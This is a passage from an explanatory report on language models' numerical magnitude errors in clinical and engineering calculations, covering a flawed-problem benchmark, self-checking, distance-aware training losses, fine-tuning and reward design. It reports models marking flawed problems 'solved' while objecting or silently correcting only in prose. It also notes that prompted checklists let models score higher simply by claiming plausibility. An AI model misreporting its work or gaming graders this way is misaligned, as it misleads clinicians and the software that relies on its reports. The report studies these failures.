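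An engineer who read those replies would see the objection, but software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose. The same could happen with a dose calculation. If a model was given a newborn's weight as 3,200 kg and treated it as 3,200 g without saying so, the pump rate would be right but the notes would still be wrong. If the model made the wrong correction, the rate would be wrong too, and the status would still be "solved".

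Models that solved more valid problems didn't always reject more flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed problems while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Thirteen of the 14 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 combined rejections. The other, an open-weight model, cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand whenever it rejected a problem. AI raters judged what each reply said, and no human expert checked their judgements.

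Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models, replacing the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the model to name the type of defect and give a reason. For comparison, they reran the original answer format at about the same time.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original format | New format | Valid problems solved, original format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 | 30 |
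| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 | 7 |

The increase in rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid ones. Sonnet 5.5 got both halves of a pair right 25 times with the new format and 26 times with the old one, so it did not benefit from the change. The new format both changed the label and asked for a reason, so the test can't show which mattered.

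The retest also showed how unstable these scores can be. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but rejected only 12 in the retest with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether the model's answers vary that much. A firm that relies on a model to reject bad inputs would need to repeat its test regularly.

None of the planted flaws was a power-of-ten error, though several were numbers beyond a limit, such as a load that would collapse the beam or a speed that would burst a turbine disk. To reject those, a model had to work out the limit and compare it with the stated value. But a tenfold error often leaves the problem solvable. If someone types the cantilever's length as 15 m instead of 1.5 m, nothing in the problem contradicts it. The study therefore shows that the best current models can act on a contradiction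 they can prove, but it does not show whether they would question a number that is merely far too large.

### Prompting a model to check itself

The simplest way to get a model to look for such errors is to ask. Wang and colleagues tried this on medical calculations with a method called Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and revises it. The cycle stops when the model reports no error or after five rounds. The table shows how the mistakes of Llama 3.1 8B changed, as labelled by another model:

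| Type of error | Step-by-step answer | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 204 | 46 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 101 |
| Adjustment for sex, race or similar | 148 | 29 |
| Clinical finding misread | 305 | 118 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 370 |
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 818 |
| Missing value | 308 | 716 |

With Self-Refine, unit errors fell by 77%, but accuracy on questions that use an equation also fell, from 8.3% to 6.8%. The rise in missing values may explain part of the drop in unit errors, because a model can't convert a value wrongly if it never uses it.

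Larger models gained little or nothing. On the same equation questions, Qwen3 14B rose from 43.4% to 47.3% and GPT-4o from 43.9% to 44.9%, while GPT-4o mini fell from 34.6% to 33.9%. Self-review gives a model no new information, so it can't supply a formula the model hasn't learned.

More specific instructions may work better. *TPS-CalcBench* gave models seven steps to follow, which called for checking the units before substituting numbers, and for comparing the result with known physical limits and the expected order of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for physical plausibility rose from 1.41 to 1.74 out of 2, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 1.05 to 1.48.

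That gain probably overstates the benefit. The seven steps closely match the grader's criteria for marking the working, so a model could score higher just by writing that its answer looked reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for accurate calculation rose only from 1.55 to 1.58. The published results don't include how many answers were off by a factor of ten, with or without the instructions.

### Why ordinary training ignores distance

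A different approach is to change how the model learns numbers. During ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of an existing text, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it did. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. For each token, the ordinary loss is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

This formula doesn't include the size of the number. Suppose the text contains "120 mg" and the model reads one digit at a time. If it gives the correct first digit, 1, a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 40% went to 2 (a dose of 220 mg) or to 9 (920 mg).

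When a number has several digits, the ordinary loss can favour the worse answer. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) points out that a prediction can match more digits and yet be further from the true value. For example, if the true value is 2.98, then 1.98 has only one wrong digit and 3.01 has three, but 3.01 is much closer.

### Losses that measure distance

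Number token loss adds a penalty for distance. As Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, describe it, the penalty multiplies the probability of each digit by its distance from the correct one and adds up the results:

penalty = sum of (probability of digit × distance from the correct digit)

In the example, a 40% probability on the digit 2 gives a penalty of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, while the same probability on the digit 9 gives 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Training adds a small fraction of this penalty to the ordinary loss.

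*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) also describes a version that squares the difference between the correct digit and the model's average digit. This version can miss errors because wrong digits can average out to the correct one. If the correct digit is 5 and the model is split evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 5 and the penalty is zero, whereas the version above gives a penalty of 3.

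Both versions treat every digit alike, whatever its place in the number. If the correct value is 120 mg, writing 220 mg is 83% too high and writing 129 mg is only 7.5% too high, even though the first error changes a digit by 1 and the second changes a digit by 9. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* and Zheng and colleagues both address this by giving more weight to digits in higher places.

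Neither version of number token loss addresses extra zeros, the most common form of tenfold error. A model that writes "1200 mg" when the text says "120 mg" has produced a 0 where the correct next token is a space or a unit. Number token loss applies only where the correct token is a number, so it adds no penalty there. The ordinary loss still applies, but it treats the extra zero like any other wrong token.

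Longer tokens don't solve this. Under the rule described earlier for GPT-5, the right dalteparin dose ends in the token "0" and the wrong one in "00". *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) proposes a newer loss that falls as the predicted numbers approach the true one. It converts each token's text to a number, and since "0" and "00" both become zero, the distance between them is zero.

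Writing a number's power of ten separately from its digits could let the loss penalise order-of-magnitude errors heavily. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) uses a format in which the model writes a sign, a power of ten and then the digits, so 72.5 becomes 725 × 10⁻¹. In that format, 120 and 1,200 differ only in the power of ten. The format is for models that predict a single measurement, though, and people don't write numbers that way in ordinary documents.

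Measured gains from these losses are small. Zheng and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B with several of them and tested it on school maths problems:

| Training loss | Correct answers | Average distance from the truth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 0.72 |
| Number token loss | 55.1% | 0.78 |
| Digit entropy loss | 57.0% | 0.63 |

Number token loss produced slightly more correct answers, but the average distance from the correct answer grew, so the wrong answers must have been further off. The researchers' own digit entropy loss gave the best result. It leaves out distance and trains the model to assign high probability to the correct digit. They argue that digits often serve as labels, as in dates and addresses, where the distance between two numbers is meaningless. When they added the distance term back to their loss, average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks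 fell from 55.1% to 54.3%.

It is unclear whether any of these losses reduces magnitude errors, because an average distance can't show how many answers were wrong by a factor of ten. Zheng and colleagues also caution that such training helps a model write a number but doesn't teach it to reason about quantities, and they list unit conversion among the separate abilities it would still need.

### Training on formulas and units

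Fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples, can teach a model knowledge that a loss function can't. In a pilot, *TPS-CalcBench* fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the right formula for problems about hypersonic flight, expanding each training problem into up to three variants. Some kept the situation but changed the speed range, so a different formula applied. Others seemed to need one formula but needed another, or required the model to say that the usual formula didn't apply.

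After fine-tuning, the model's overall score on problems held back from training rose from 71.8 to 81.5 out of 100. Most of the improvement was in two specialised topics, where scores rose from 18.3 to 46.5 and from 24.7 to 46.4. Scores rose by about three points on two topics that textbooks cover widely. The fine-tuned model still gave some implausible results, which the researchers attribute to a lack of physical intuition about how large an answer should be. The training and test problems came from the same textbook, so the pilot doesn't show how the model would do on problems from other sources.

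None of these studies trained a model specifically on units and dimensions, though the examples would be easy to produce. A program could write thousands of correct conversions, such as 3,630 cm = 36.3 m, and pair each with a false version that changes the unit but not the number, such as 3,630 cm = 3,630 m. The model would learn to accept the first and reject the second. This may work, because extra training greatly improved small models' comparisons of numbers in the study by Yuchi and colleagues. The test would need to use units and types of calculation absent from the training examples, since a model could otherwise memorise the common conversions.

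### Rewards for the finished answer

Reinforcement learning scores the whole answer instead of each token. The model answers a question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* applies this to number prediction. For clinical calculations, the simplest reward would be MedCalc-Bench's pass mark, which would give 1 point to an answer within 5% of the correct value and 0 to any other.

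Another option is the lenient scoring rule for rough estimates described earlier, which *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) also uses:

reward = 1 − |log error| ÷ 3, or 0 if that is negative

The table applies both rewards, and an equal mixture of the two, to the infant's dose of 120 mg.

| Answer | Error | Pass or fail | Log error | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mg | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
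| 127.2 mg | 6% too high | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 240 mg | Double | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1,200 mg | Tenfold | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 120,000 mg | Thousandfold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pass-or-fail grading gives a model no credit for reducing a thousandfold error to a 6% error. If every attempt at a hard question fails, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The log-error reward fixes this but gives far too much credit for ordinary mistakes, since an answer that doubles the correct dose still earns 0.90.

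The choice of reward can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and otherwise wrong by a factor of a thousand, while a second is right 55% of the time and otherwise 6% too high. A pass-or-fail reward gives the first, more dangerous model the higher score, 0.60 to 0.55. The second, safer model scores higher under the log-error reward, by almost 1.00 to 0.60, and under the mixture, by 0.77 to 0.60.

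The reward also affects whether a model learns to answer at all. If withholding an answer scores zero, guessing is always at least as good, and under the log-error reward even a tenfold overdose scores 0.67. Yang and Wang mention this kind of scoring as one possible reason why models answer impossible problems. If a model's answer is either right or tenfold off, withholding would have to score 0.993 for the mixture to make the model answer only when it is at least 99% sure. A simpler option is to subtract points for large errors, so that a tenfold overdose scores well below no answer.

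These comparisons are calculations, and none of the studies above tested them by training a model on clinical problems with reinforcement learning. Ming and colleagues measured the clearest gain from training on such problems, but they used a different method, doubling Llama 3 8B's score by teaching it to write programs. None of these training studies counted tenfold errors before and after training, on familiar tasks or new ones. A hospital could test whether training reduced these errors by leaving several drugs and units out of the training examples, planting tenfold errors in questions about those drugs and units, and comparing the original and trained models on errors caught and false alarms.
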